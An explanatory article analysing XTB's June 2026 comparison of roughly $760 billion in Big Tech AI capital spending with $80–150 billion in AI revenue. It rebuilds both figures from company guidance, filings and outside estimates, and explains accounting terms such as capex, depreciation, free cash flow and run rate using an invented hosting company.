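# The gap between Big Tech's 2026 AI spending and AI revenue, as cited in June 2026

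## What XTB published in June 2026

In June 2026 XTB, a retail broker in Warsaw, compared about $760 billion of spending on AI in 2026 by the largest technology companies with $80–150 billion of revenue from AI products. These companies buy chips and build data centres first, and count on selling enough AI services later to recover the cost. Investors were arguing about whether revenue would catch up.

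Investors call the big spenders hyperscalers, meaning the companies that run the largest fleets of data centres. They are usually listed as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and Oracle, though some counts leave Oracle out. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, uses the same five as examples. The research group Epoch AI estimates that these five owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

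XTB makes its money from people who trade. In its results for 2025, XTB (2026) reported 2.16 million clients and €506.7 million of revenue, about 93% of it from contracts for difference on commodities, share indices and currencies. A contract for difference pays the client the change in the price of something, such as gold or the S&P 500, without the client owning it. The individual shares XTB's clients traded most were Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in AI data centres, and Tesla. So when XTB publishes an article on whether the AI boom will pay off, many of its clients have money at stake in the answer.

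The short article *Will massive AI investments bring dark clouds over Wall Street* is by Eryk Szmyd, a financial markets analyst at XTB. It is undated, but XTB had it online by 19 June 2026 and ran the same text in several regional editions. At the foot of one edition, XTB labels it a "marketing communication" under European Union rules on financial markets and says it is not an investment recommendation. XTB also describes the material there as "devoid of any evaluation elements", which is hard to reconcile with Szmyd's judgment that the gap between the performance of software and memory-chip shares is unhealthy. Readers in the United Arab Emirates got a general notice that the text is not financial advice.

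### The argument

Szmyd writes that the largest technology companies "could spend as much as $760 billion" on AI infrastructure in 2026, while revenue directly from AI products is "unofficially estimated" at $80–150 billion. The wording is firmer in the summary at the top of the page, where the companies "are expected to spend approximately" $760 billion and the revenue is "projected". The $760 billion is therefore an upper limit in the body of the article but a central estimate in the summary, which most people who repeat the figure will have read.

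Szmyd calculates from these totals that the sector is investing "between five and nine dollars" for each dollar of projected AI revenue. The lower figure is about right, since 760 divided by 150 is 5.1, but 760 divided by 80 is 9.5, so the upper figure should be nine and a half. The upper ratio is nearly twice the lower one entirely because of the range in projected revenue, since Szmyd gives spending as a single number.

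Szmyd observes that hyperscalers' valuations have been falling relative to those of semiconductor companies, and reads this as investors rewarding the suppliers of the boom while growing more demanding towards the companies that finance it. Shares in memory-chip makers had surged, while software shares had lagged for several quarters. The weakness in software worries Szmyd more, because software companies sell the finished product to the customer, and whoever does that usually earns the highest margins. If investors doubt those companies, the reason for building so much computing capacity weakens too. Using long-run totals of $3 trillion of spending and $7 trillion of revenue, Szmyd concludes that a meaningful return would still take many years.

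Companies increasingly finance the spending by borrowing and selling new shares. Szmyd cites a record bond offering by Nvidia and a Morgan Stanley forecast of AI-related debt sales, and warns that borrowing that grows this fast has often come before investors revised their expectations. But Szmyd also notes that the largest companies still generate enormous amounts of cash and can raise money fairly cheaply, and that some of the spending may be defensive, meant to keep a search engine or an office suite competitive. Defensive spending weakens the headline comparison more than Szmyd acknowledges. If Alphabet spends money to stop users from leaving its search engine, the return is advertising revenue it did not lose, which no tally of "AI products" will include.

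The article closes with two scenarios. In the bearish one, AI spending proves too high for the revenue that follows, companies cut back and share prices fall. In the other, AI repeats the history of cloud computing, which also looked overbuilt for years before it became very profitable. Szmyd says only that the bearish case "cannot be dismissed". Neither scenario has a probability or a date, so later events cannot easily prove the article right or wrong, though company results can test its two dollar figures.

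### Where the figures come from

Szmyd cites Morgan Stanley for the debt forecast but gives no source or method for the $760 billion or the $80–150 billion, so any account of how XTB arrived at either figure is a reconstruction. The article has no table of company budgets that adds up to $760 billion. Szmyd mentions the five usual hyperscalers as companies that have kept raising their budgets, but never states that the total covers only those five. The revenue figure is even vaguer, because it could mean the hyperscalers' own AI sales or everybody's, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude. Szmyd also does not explain what counts as an AI product.

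On 10 June, Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reported that the same five companies would spend three-quarters of a trillion dollars on AI data centres by the end of the year, according to their own statements. XTB's spending figure is within 2% of that, so it was probably a common estimate at the time rather than Szmyd's own calculation.

A second article by Szmyd, online by 8 July, supports that reading. It covers Meta's plan to rent out some of its computing capacity and puts the year's spending at "approximately USD 750 billion", attributed only to "estimates". Szmyd does not explain why this is $10 billion lower than the June figure, but the difference barely changes the ratios of spending to revenue, which become 5.0 and 9.4. The July article does not mention the $80–150 billion of revenue. In June Szmyd had treated overspending as a real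 possibility, but in July Szmyd called it "rather naive" to assume that these companies would invest trillions only to destroy shareholder value, and pointed to forecasts of fast-growing cash flow from 2028. This shift from worry to optimism took about three weeks, while the spending figure hardly changed, which suggests that the spending total alone is weak evidence of whether the companies are overspending.

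### The accounting terms, with one small company

Szmyd's comparison mixes numbers that accountants keep separate. To illustrate how they are related, consider an invented company, Larch Hosting, that rents servers to businesses running AI software. On 1 January it buys $90 million of new servers, and during the year its customers pay it $100 million.

The $100 million is revenue, the value of what Larch sold before subtracting any costs. The $90 million is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on assets that will last for years. Larch expects the servers to work for six years, so it subtracts a sixth of their price, $15 million, from each year's profit rather than the whole $90 million from this year's. Accountants call this yearly charge depreciation. The *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission,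 explains that companies spread the cost of such assets over the periods in which they use them. Larch's older equipment adds another $10 million of depreciation.

| Larch Hosting, one year | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 |
| Power, staff and other running costs | −40 |
| **EBITDA** | **60** |
| Depreciation (15 on new servers, 10 on old) | −25 |
| Operating profit | 35 |
| Interest | −3 |
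| Tax, at 25% of the remaining 32 | −8 |
| **Net profit** | **24** |
| Depreciation added back | +25 |
| Cash from operations | 49 |
| Capex | −90 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−41** |

EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Amortisation is the equivalent of depreciation for intangible assets, such as patents. Lenders often compare EBITDA with a company's debt because it roughly measures what the business earns before paying interest and tax. But it leaves out the cost of servers, which is a serious omission for a company whose main expense is servers. If Larch's new machines wore out in three years instead of six, its depreciation would rise by $15 million and its net profit would drop to about $13 million, but its EBITDA would still be $60 million.

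The bottom half of the table shows how a profitable company can run short of cash. Larch made a net profit of $24 million. Depreciation reduced that profit but used no cash this year, so the calculation adds it back, which gives $49 million of cash from operations. Subtracting the $90 million Larch paid for servers this year leaves its free cash flow, minus $41 million. If Larch buys no more servers the following year, and its sales and other costs stay the same, its net profit is again $24 million because the depreciation continues. Its free cash flow, however, rises by the full price of the servers, to $49 million.

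A cash flow statement has the same structure for a company of any size. In a specimen that SEC staff prepared for small businesses, a company starts with net income of $435,000, adds back $4,500 of depreciation, and makes small adjustments for unpaid bills and stock to reach operating cash of $445,050. Subtracting the $185,000 it spends on property and equipment leaves free cash flow of $260,050. The specimen doesn't include that last figure, because free cash flow is not an official accounting measure. In guidance reproduced in Deloitte's *4.11 Presentation of Free Cash Flow*, SEC staff allow companies to publish it but warn that it has no uniform definition, so two companies' figures can differ because one subtracts something the other leaves in.

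Larch's free cash flow is negative $41 million, so it sells $50 million of bonds on the day it buys the servers. A bond is a loan that investors can trade among themselves. Larch promises to pay 6% interest a year, which is the $3 million in the table, and to return the $50 million on a fixed date. The bond money leaves Larch with $9 million more in the bank at the end of the year than at the start, so a rising cash balance doesn't prove that a business brings in enough cash to cover its spending.

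Larch's interest rate depends on how safe lenders think it is. If Larch pays 6% on a bond and the US government pays 4% on one of the same length, Larch's credit spread is two percentage points. Rating agencies such as S&P grade the risk of default, and an S&P grade of BBB− or higher counts as investment grade. Many pension funds and insurers buy few or no bonds rated lower, so a company that loses its investment-grade rating usually has fewer willing lenders and a wider spread.

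The term "run rate" also matters for XTB's revenue figure. It means revenue from the latest month or quarter, multiplied up to a full year. Larch's customers paid $100 million over the year, but its sales were growing and reached $11 million in December. Multiplying that by 12 gives a year-end run rate of $132 million. Both figures are correct, but a salesperson will prefer the run rate because it is higher.

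The difference is much bigger for AI companies. Willison (2026), a software developer, collected Anthropic's announcements, which show its run rate rising from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February, $30 billion in early April and more than $47 billion in May. Willison also quotes a Reuters Breakingviews report, based on one unnamed source, that Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adding a month of subscriptions multiplied by 12. Anthropic's booked revenue became public in October, when it filed the document that US companies must publish before they sell shares to the public. It was $16.3 billion for the first six months of 2026 (Nolan, 2026). Doubling that gives $32.6 billion for a year, about $14 billion less than the May run rate. Szmyd does not specify whether the $80–150 billion is a run rate or the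 revenue that companies would book over the whole of 2026.

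## How the $760 billion spending figure is built

Totals like XTB's $760 billion usually come from adding up several companies' guidance, the rough forecasts of the year's capex that they give investors. Where a company gives a range, the journalist or analyst takes the midpoint. The other method starts from consensus, the average of what stock analysts predict, which can be higher than guidance if analysts think the companies will raise their budgets again. Both methods require choosing which companies to count, and the usual disagreement is over whether to include Oracle.

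*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the other four companies' January, July and October guidance. Microsoft's April figure comes from its earnings call (Microsoft, 2026), and Meta's comes from *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan). The April figures for Amazon and Alphabet repeat their January guidance, so they may be too low.

| Guidance for 2026 capex, $ billion | January | April | July | October |
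|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 (January figure) | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 175–185 (January figure) | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| **Sum of midpoints** | **645** | **705** | **732.5** | **730** |

Microsoft accounts for $50 billion of the $60 billion rise between January and April, but much of that may not reflect a change in its plans. In its January outlook, Microsoft gave no total for the calendar year and said only that capex would dip in the next quarter. The January sum used an outsider's estimate of $140 billion for Microsoft, which was later replaced with the company's own, higher figure. Only Meta clearly raised its guidance over those months, by $10 billion at each end of its range.

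### Does the sum reach $760 billion?

XTB's article appeared between the April and July updates. By then Microsoft expected to spend $190 billion and Meta $125–145 billion. Amazon and Alphabet each added $20 billion to their guidance at some point between January and July. The four companies' spending adds up to $705 billion without those two increases and $745 billion with both. Oracle would therefore have to account for between $15 billion and $55 billion of the $760 billion total.

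That is plausible. *Big Tech's $750 Billion AI Debt Binge* (Ehsan, 2026) gives Oracle's free cash flow as minus $23.7 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended in May. Unless Oracle's operations lost cash, its capex must have been more than $23.7 billion. The five-company sum in June was then at least $729 billion, and probably more.

Adding the top of each company's range, with the higher figures for Amazon and Alphabet, also gives exactly $760 billion without Oracle: 220 + 205 + 145 + 190 = 760. XTB's phrase "as much as" would fit a sum of upper limits, but this one works only if Amazon and Alphabet had both announced their increases by mid-June. A sum that includes Oracle is the more likely origin, because Axios reached a total of about $750 billion from the five companies' own statements. This is only a guess, though, since the arithmetic doesn't show which companies XTB counted.

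### The other totals in circulation

Several competing totals circulated in mid-2026, the lowest of which was $700 billion. After the April results, the host of a Reuters podcast, whom Ehsan quotes, said that the hyperscalers' spending for the year "has now topped $700 billion". That fits the four-company sum of $705 billion. In late October, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) still put the same four companies' spending at more than $700 billion.

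CoBank, a lender to rural businesses in the United States, also arrived at $700 billion, up from $400 billion in 2025, according to BriefGlance's summary, *AI Capex Surge Expected to Continue as Hyperscalers Spend $700B in 2026*. The summary calls this "AI-related" capex, but the figure almost certainly includes other spending, since it is about equal to the total capex four companies planned.

CNBC's figure in June was $750 billion. In a broadcast that Ehsan quotes, its reporter Kate Rooney described this as spending by "the biggest tech companies", which doesn't specify the companies included. The extra $50 billion could come from Oracle's spending or from increases at Amazon and Alphabet. Oracle is the better guess because Axios reported the same total for five named companies a few days earlier.

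The remaining two totals are consensus figures. Kharkov, in *Analysts see U.S. hyperscalers spending $755 billion on capex in 2026*, cites Goldman Sachs data showing that analysts expect the largest American hyperscalers to spend $755 billion, 83% more than in 2025. The fund manager Vanguard gives $777 billion for 2026 and $416 billion for 2025 in an undated chart, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

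The two consensus figures differ by $22 billion, more likely because analysts' 2026 forecasts changed between the dates Goldman and Vanguard collected them than because the firms count different companies. Goldman's growth rate implies about $413 billion for 2025, almost the same starting point as Vanguard's, which suggests that they cover similar companies. If Vanguard's chart is the later of the two, the gap would be consistent with the rise in guidance by July.

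Vanguard does not name its companies, but the chart shows that they spent $241 billion in 2024. Fitzgerald's four companies spent about $250 billion that year, a figure calculated from the remark that their $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% of the 2024 total. A list that added Oracle to those four should have a higher total than Fitzgerald's, so Vanguard either leaves Oracle out or counts only cash spending and ignores leases.

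XTB's $760 billion is within 1% of Goldman's consensus and a little over 2% below Vanguard's.

### What the companies' figures count

A sum of guidance assumes that every company reports the same thing over the same twelve months. They do not.

Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June and Oracle's from June to May, so neither matches the calendar year. Microsoft gives investors a separate calendar-year forecast, which differs greatly from its fiscal-year figure. It spent $73 billion in the first half of 2026, which falls in its fiscal 2026, and based on its October guidance will spend about $97 billion in the second half, which does not. Oracle's fiscal 2026 is an even worse stand-in for calendar 2026, because seven of its twelve months fall in 2025.

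Leases complicate the figure further. A company that needs a data centre can build one or rent one from a developer for many years. When a lease covers most of a building's life, accountants treat it much like a purchase and call it a finance lease. Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease as capex in the quarter the lease begins, even though it pays the rent over many years. It leaves all other leases, called operating leases, out of capex.

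The same quarter can therefore have two capex figures. For January to March 2026, Microsoft reported $31.9 billion, including $4.7 billion of finance leases, but it paid $30.9 billion in cash for property and equipment. The difference is smaller than the value of the leases because Microsoft doesn't always pay for equipment in the quarter when it arrives. Ehsan's list of first-quarter spending uses the cash figure, while Fitzgerald's third-quarter total includes finance leases. With the third-quarter payments in AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call, Microsoft's capex for the first nine months comes to $118 billion and its cash payments to $106 billion.

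In July, a change in how Microsoft accounts for leases lowered the total by $15 billion. Microsoft (2026) cut its capex forecast for the year from $190 billion to about $175 billion because it now assumes that data centres and offices last 25 years instead of 15, and it told investors that its plans were otherwise unchanged. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as operating leases, which are excluded from capex. Microsoft will use the same buildings and pay the same rent. Under the old treatment, the July sum of midpoints would be $747.5 billion instead of $732.5 billion. Anyone who compared the April and July totals without knowing this would have thought that Microsoft was cutting back.

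The sum leaves out some construction. Meta has a 20% stake in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will start renting the buildings in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald does not know whether even Meta's share of the cost, about $8 billion, will appear in its reported capex.

Amazon has the opposite problem, because its capex includes warehouses and a delivery network, which have little to do with AI. In the third quarter, its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion capex. That is 65%, although Fitzgerald gives the share as "over 73%". Fitzgerald's growth rates imply that the share was about 79% in the quarter before. If the share for the whole year falls between 65% and 79%, about $46–77 billion of Amazon's $220 billion is for something other than the cloud. Even the low end of that range is about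 6% of XTB's total.

Higher component prices also inflate the figures. Microsoft warned in January that rising memory prices would affect its capex, and in April it attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion budget, or 13%, to costlier components. Meta also cited component prices when it raised its guidance in April. If all four companies faced the same 13%, price increases would account for more than $90 billion of the June sum of at least $705 billion, though only Microsoft's $25 billion is a company figure. Investors need to recoup the money whether it buys more servers or covers higher prices, but the price increases make rising spending a less reliable sign of how much computing power the companies are adding.

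### How much of it is for AI

XTB described all $760 billion as AI spending. The AI share is certainly smaller, but the companies' reports allow only rough estimates because the same equipment serves several purposes.

In the first half of 2026, about two-thirds of Microsoft's capex went on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation, and CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every server. By the third quarter the share had risen to about three-quarters, partly because of higher memory and storage costs, as AlphaSense notes. At Alphabet, servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, and data centres made up the other 35%.

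These shares differ from the share spent on AI, though the two are sometimes confused. Some of the servers replace old machines. In January, Microsoft listed replacing worn-out equipment among the uses of its new hardware but didn't say how much it cost. Other servers run ordinary cloud services such as databases. But the buildings outside the 65% house AI chips too. Counting all the servers overstates AI spending and leaving out the buildings understates it, so the two errors may partly cancel. Applying a 65% share to the whole $760 billion would give about $490 billion.

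Another approach is to subtract what the companies would have spent without the AI boom. Vanguard's chart shows hyperscaler capex of $159 billion in 2022 and $154 billion in 2023, before most of the surge. If non-AI business still needed about $155 billion a year, the other $605 billion of XTB's total, or 80%, would be for AI. This is probably too high, because cloud computing was already growing before the boom and would have needed more equipment by 2026, and Amazon would have kept building warehouses.

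An AI share of 75% falls between these estimates and would put AI spending at $570 billion. An AI-only figure of $400–500 billion is less consistent with June's guidance. At a 75% share, it implies total capex of roughly $530–670 billion, which fits January's $645 billion but not the $705 billion or more that the companies were planning by June.

### What the companies had spent by the autumn

Actual spending is a firmer measure than guidance, and figures for the first three quarters were public by the end of October. The table combines Fitzgerald's figures, Microsoft's own reports, and Ehsan's first-quarter figures for Amazon and Alphabet. Amazon's second-quarter figure and Meta's first- and second-quarter figures are calculated from Fitzgerald's growth rates and totals.

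| Capex in 2026, $ billion | January–March | April–June | July–September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44 | 55 | 79 | 178 |
| Alphabet | 36 | 45 | 51 | 132 |
| Meta | 20 | 31 | 35 | 86 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 41 | 45 | 118 |
| **Total** | **132** | **172** | **210** | **514** |

Fitzgerald's own total for the nine months is slightly higher, at more than $515 billion, perhaps because the first-quarter figure for Amazon leaves out some leases. Spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than in the same quarter of 2025.

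Only Microsoft fell short of its plans, spending $45.2 billion in the quarter against a forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). In October it also cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. Unlike July's reduction, this one reflects capacity that Microsoft does not yet have, but it only postpones the spending. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. The four companies' combined guidance now ran from $720 billion to $740 billion.

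Subtracting the nine months' spending from that guidance gives the amount left for the fourth quarter. Alphabet has $63–73 billion left, Meta $49–59 billion and Microsoft about $52 billion, all well above their third-quarter spending. Amazon has only $42 billion left, about half of what it spent in the third quarter, which is odd during a record expansion. This is probably because of leases again. Amazon's guidance is for "cash CapEx", while Fitzgerald's third-quarter figure for Amazon includes finance leases, so the subtraction mixes two measures.

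If Amazon spent as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, and the others kept to their guidance, the four companies would spend about $757–777 billion for the year, including Amazon's leases. XTB's figure would then be about right or slightly low, even without Oracle. The four companies' guidance alone adds up to $20–40 billion less than $760 billion, but adding Oracle would probably make up most or all of the difference. Either way, XTB's figure has held up well as an estimate of total capex, and its larger error was calling all of it AI spending.

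### Early guidance for 2027

In October the companies described their 2027 spending without giving dollar figures. Amazon told investors to expect "meaningfully more" capex than in 2026, and Alphabet said its own would "increase significantly". According to AlphaSense, Microsoft expects its spending to grow faster in the first half of 2027 as the delayed capacity arrives and it buys more CPUs and GPUs. Fitzgerald infers that the four companies will spend about $1 trillion in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown in AI development.

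Analysts expect slightly more: the consensus in Vanguard's chart is about $1.1 trillion for 2027, and VT Markets' *Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs foresee $1.1 trillion AI spending by 2027* attributes the same figure to the two banks. After that, the consensus is nearly flat at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Forecasts that far ahead deserve little weight, since guidance for a single year can change by tens of billions of dollars in a few months.

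Vanguard's five bars for 2026 to 2030 add up to about $5.4 trillion. XTB put hyperscalers' AI spending by 2030 at roughly $3 trillion, a mark the consensus would pass around the end of 2028. The two totals are consistent only if a little over half of the capex is for AI. But XTB counted all of the capex as AI spending in its 2026 figure, and on that basis its $3 trillion total is far too low.

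## How the $80–150 billion revenue figure can be rebuilt

No hyperscaler reports AI sales as a line in its accounts, though all of them publish their capex. Estimating total AI sales means collecting executives' remarks, press reports and outside estimates, then removing sales that two companies have both counted. Totals built from the figures available in spring 2026 still come close to both ends of XTB's range.

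### Why no official total exists

US accounting rules require listed companies to report results by segment, but the segments follow how managers run the business. Microsoft would have to report AI separately only if its top management ran AI as a separate business. If it runs AI as one layer of its cloud division, a separate AI segment would break the rule, according to Philipp Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (2026).

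Dubach, an independent author, compiled AI revenue figures for 68 companies from public documents. Only four report AI revenue, or something close to it, in their official filings. Three of these, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, make chips. The fourth, CoreWeave, rents out AI servers and got 67% of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft. All four sell mostly to other technology companies rather than to the businesses that end up using the AI.

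AI revenue is even harder to estimate for Alphabet and Meta, because much of what they gain from AI shows up in search and advertising revenue, and outsiders can't tell how much of that AI produced. Google Cloud sells AI directly but doesn't give a dollar figure for those sales. Dubach guesses $10–15 billion a year by applying growth of about 800% to an estimated base of $1.5–2 billion. An 800% increase multiplies the base by nine, which gives $13.5–18 billion, so the guess looks slightly low.

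### Adding up the spring disclosures

Four companies account for most of any total. Microsoft and AWS told investors that their AI revenue run rates in spring 2026 were $37 billion and $15 billion, respectively. OpenAI's was about $25 billion at the end of February, according to an anonymous source in Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive put his company's at $19 billion at a Morgan Stanley conference.

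The table uses Dubach's figures for these four and for everyone else.

| AI run rates, spring 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 37 |
| AWS | 15 |
| OpenAI | 25 |
| Anthropic | 19 |
| OpenAI models resold by Microsoft | −11 |
| Anthropic models resold by cloud companies | −7 |
| **Four largest, net** | **78** |
| Palantir, IBM, Baidu and Alibaba | 19 |
| Smaller AI products at listed software companies | 3 |
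| Other private AI companies | 6 |
| Server makers and CoreWeave, net of overlaps | 9 |
| **All disclosed or estimated** | **115** |
| Google Cloud, Meta, Oracle and others that give no figure | 15–25 |
| **Total** | **130–140** |

The four largest companies alone have $78 billion in AI revenue, close to XTB's lower figure of $80 billion. Adding the other companies, with a guess for those that disclose nothing, brings the total to $130–140 billion, a little below XTB's upper figure of $150 billion.

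Microsoft's and AWS's AI sales, plus Dubach's guess for Google Cloud's, add up to $62–67 billion, which is below XTB's range. XTB's figure therefore probably includes the sales of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, although the companies doing most of the spending receive only part of that money.

Dubach's own totals are somewhat higher than the table's, with a range of $100–135 billion, a midpoint of $123 billion, and a ceiling of about $150 billion including the undisclosed revenue. The $7 billion deduction for Anthropic may explain most of the difference. Dubach reports making it, but the components listed for the lowest estimate add up to $63 billion with AWS still at its full $15 billion.

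The ceiling matches XTB's upper figure, and Dubach published it in May, a month before XTB's article. Szmyd could have taken the figure from Dubach, but nothing in Dubach's work corresponds to the $80 billion. Other people could also easily have reached $150 billion, since it is a round number.

### What filings and executives support

Dubach grades each figure by the quality of its source, ranking official filings highest and outside estimates lowest. Counting only figures from filings and dollar amounts that executives gave on earnings calls, the total is $63.2 billion. Adding the server makers' margins and CoreWeave's sales to customers other than Microsoft raises it to about $72.5 billion. These are the firmest figures, and Dubach recommends them to lenders.

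The $63.2 billion total is probably too low, even by its own method. It excludes OpenAI because the company's run rate comes from press reports, but it still subtracts $11 billion from Microsoft for sales that also appear in OpenAI's figures. With OpenAI excluded, those sales are counted only once, so the $11 billion should be added back, which gives about $74 billion.

There are other reasons to treat the census as one person's estimate. The May report credits server makers with $7.25 billion after subtracting overlaps, but the web version that Dubach updated in August gives $10.75 billion. Dubach also puts the uncertainty in the revenue figures at 30% either way. Applied to the $123 billion midpoint, that gives $86–160 billion, slightly wider than XTB's range.

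A bigger problem is that the figures went out of date quickly. Dubach's snapshot is from mid-May but uses $19 billion for Anthropic, whose announced run rate was above $47 billion that month. Replacing the $19 billion with $47 billion raises the $115 billion subtotal to $143 billion, or to about $133 billion if the resale deduction grows in proportion. An up-to-date sum would already have been in the upper half of XTB's range when XTB published it in June.

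### Sales through partners

Many businesses buy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through a cloud company they already use. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Claude, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Accountants call this gross reporting. OpenAI reports some of its partner sales net, recording only the part it keeps. When Microsoft sells an OpenAI model through Azure, its cloud service, OpenAI keeps 20%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, so a $100 sale adds only $20 to OpenAI's revenue.

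Both methods can comply with the accounting rules. The choice depends on whether the AI company is the principal, meaning it controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service, or an agent for someone else's sale. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

This difference caused a $20 billion error in the autumn. On 29 September, *Scoop: OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) reported a run rate of almost $70 billion, citing people familiar with OpenAI's finances. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected it to $50 billion. The higher figure came from information given to investors, which counted partner sales in full so that investors could compare OpenAI with Anthropic. A Reuters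 source in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* also put the September figure at almost $50 billion.

The correction gives a rough estimate of how much Microsoft sells. OpenAI books a fifth of Azure's sales of its models. If the missing $20 billion was the other four-fifths, customers were paying Microsoft about $25 billion a year for OpenAI's models, more than double the $11 billion in Dubach's spring count. That is a large increase for half a year, but Mills's September sources also said that OpenAI's sales to businesses had more than doubled since July.

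Anthropic would lose much less by switching to net reporting. One person familiar with its finances told Axios that its revenue would fall by 6–10%, and the company's own figures for 2025 are consistent with that estimate. That year, 47% of its revenue came through Amazon and Google, which kept about $351 million in fees, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese-language account of a Reuters report. Those fees were 16% of the partner sales and 7.7% of Anthropic's total revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that the share of sales through cloud marketplaces was almost the same in the first half of 2026, at 48%.

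The choice of method adds 40% to OpenAI's run rate but has only a modest effect on Anthropic's. Microsoft keeps about 80% of an Azure sale, while Amazon and Google keep about 16% of theirs.

These percentages also suggest that Dubach's resale deductions are too large. If Azure sold $11 billion of OpenAI models and OpenAI booked 20% of that, only about $2 billion appears in both companies' figures. For Anthropic, 48% of a $19 billion run rate is about $9 billion of partner sales. If the cloud companies act as agents and book only their fee, the overlap is about $1.5 billion, rather than the $7 billion that Dubach describes as an assumption. The two deductions together should perhaps be $4 billion instead of $18 billion.

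### OpenAI's payments to Microsoft

Dubach's list omits a much larger overlap. OpenAI rents computing power from Microsoft and gives it a share of revenue. When a ChatGPT subscriber pays $20, OpenAI counts the $20 as revenue and passes part of it to Microsoft, which counts that part as revenue again.

*Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributes about 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI. At the $37 billion run rate, that share is about $26 billion, which leaves $11 billion from all other customers. Dubach does almost exactly the reverse, removing $11 billion as overlap and keeping $26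 billion.

Whether to subtract OpenAI's payments to Microsoft depends on what the total is meant to measure. The payments are real revenue for Microsoft and help pay for its data centres. But a total of what final customers spend on AI should exclude them, because it already includes OpenAI's own sales.

Anthropic's payments raise the same issue at Amazon and Google, its two largest suppliers of computing power. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic spent about $5.5 billion, or 48% of its second-quarter revenue, on computing and infrastructure. AWS's AI run rate probably includes some of that, though AWS does not disclose how much.

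Using the smaller resale deductions and excluding OpenAI's payments reduces the table's $115 billion subtotal to about $104 billion. If all of AWS's AI revenue came from AI developers whose sales are already in the sum, the subtotal would be about $90 billion. Adding $15–25 billion to these two figures for companies that disclose nothing gives $105–129 billion, well inside XTB's range.

Investors, not just final customers, fund OpenAI's payments, however. In 2025 OpenAI lost $38.5 billion on $13.07 billion of revenue, according to audited figures reported by Quartz (2026). Part of Microsoft's AI revenue is therefore money that OpenAI raised rather than earned, and that revenue could shrink if investors became less willing to fund OpenAI.

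### Four published totals for 2025

Other published estimates of AI revenue vary by far more than any of these corrections. Dubach compares four estimates for 2025, and the largest is 40 times the smallest.

| Source | 2025 total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | $37 billion | What US businesses spent on generative AI |
| Sum of vendors' run rates | $100–135 billion | AI sales worldwide, after removing chips sold to other vendors |
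| IDC | $307 billion | AI software, services and related hardware bought by organisations |
| Gartner | $1,478 billion | All of the above more broadly, plus chips, servers, phones and PCs with AI features |

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at US companies in November 2025 and scaled up their answers to estimate total spending. About $19 billion of the total went on applications, $12.5 billion on access to models, and the rest on training and other infrastructure. The survey leaves out consumers, other countries and older kinds of AI. Its total matches Microsoft's spring run rate only by coincidence.

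The $307 billion total from IDC, a market research firm, includes older forms of AI, such as systems that predict demand or detect fraud, and much of the installation work. Dubach estimates that $60–80 billion of the total is consulting and other services that AI vendors never book as revenue, and that another $40–60 billion is resellers' margin. IDC also estimates AI infrastructure at $318 billion, but adding that to the $307 billion would count some hardware twice.

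Gartner, another research firm, uses the widest definition. It counts the full price of any phone with generative AI features, so a $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter adds $1,200 to Gartner's total and nothing to IDC's. Phones are its largest category, at $298 billion, and generative AI models are its smallest, at $14.2 billion. The figure for models is less than the $17.7 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic together booked in 2025, but Gartner may count some of their sales as applications, and it made the forecast in September 2025.

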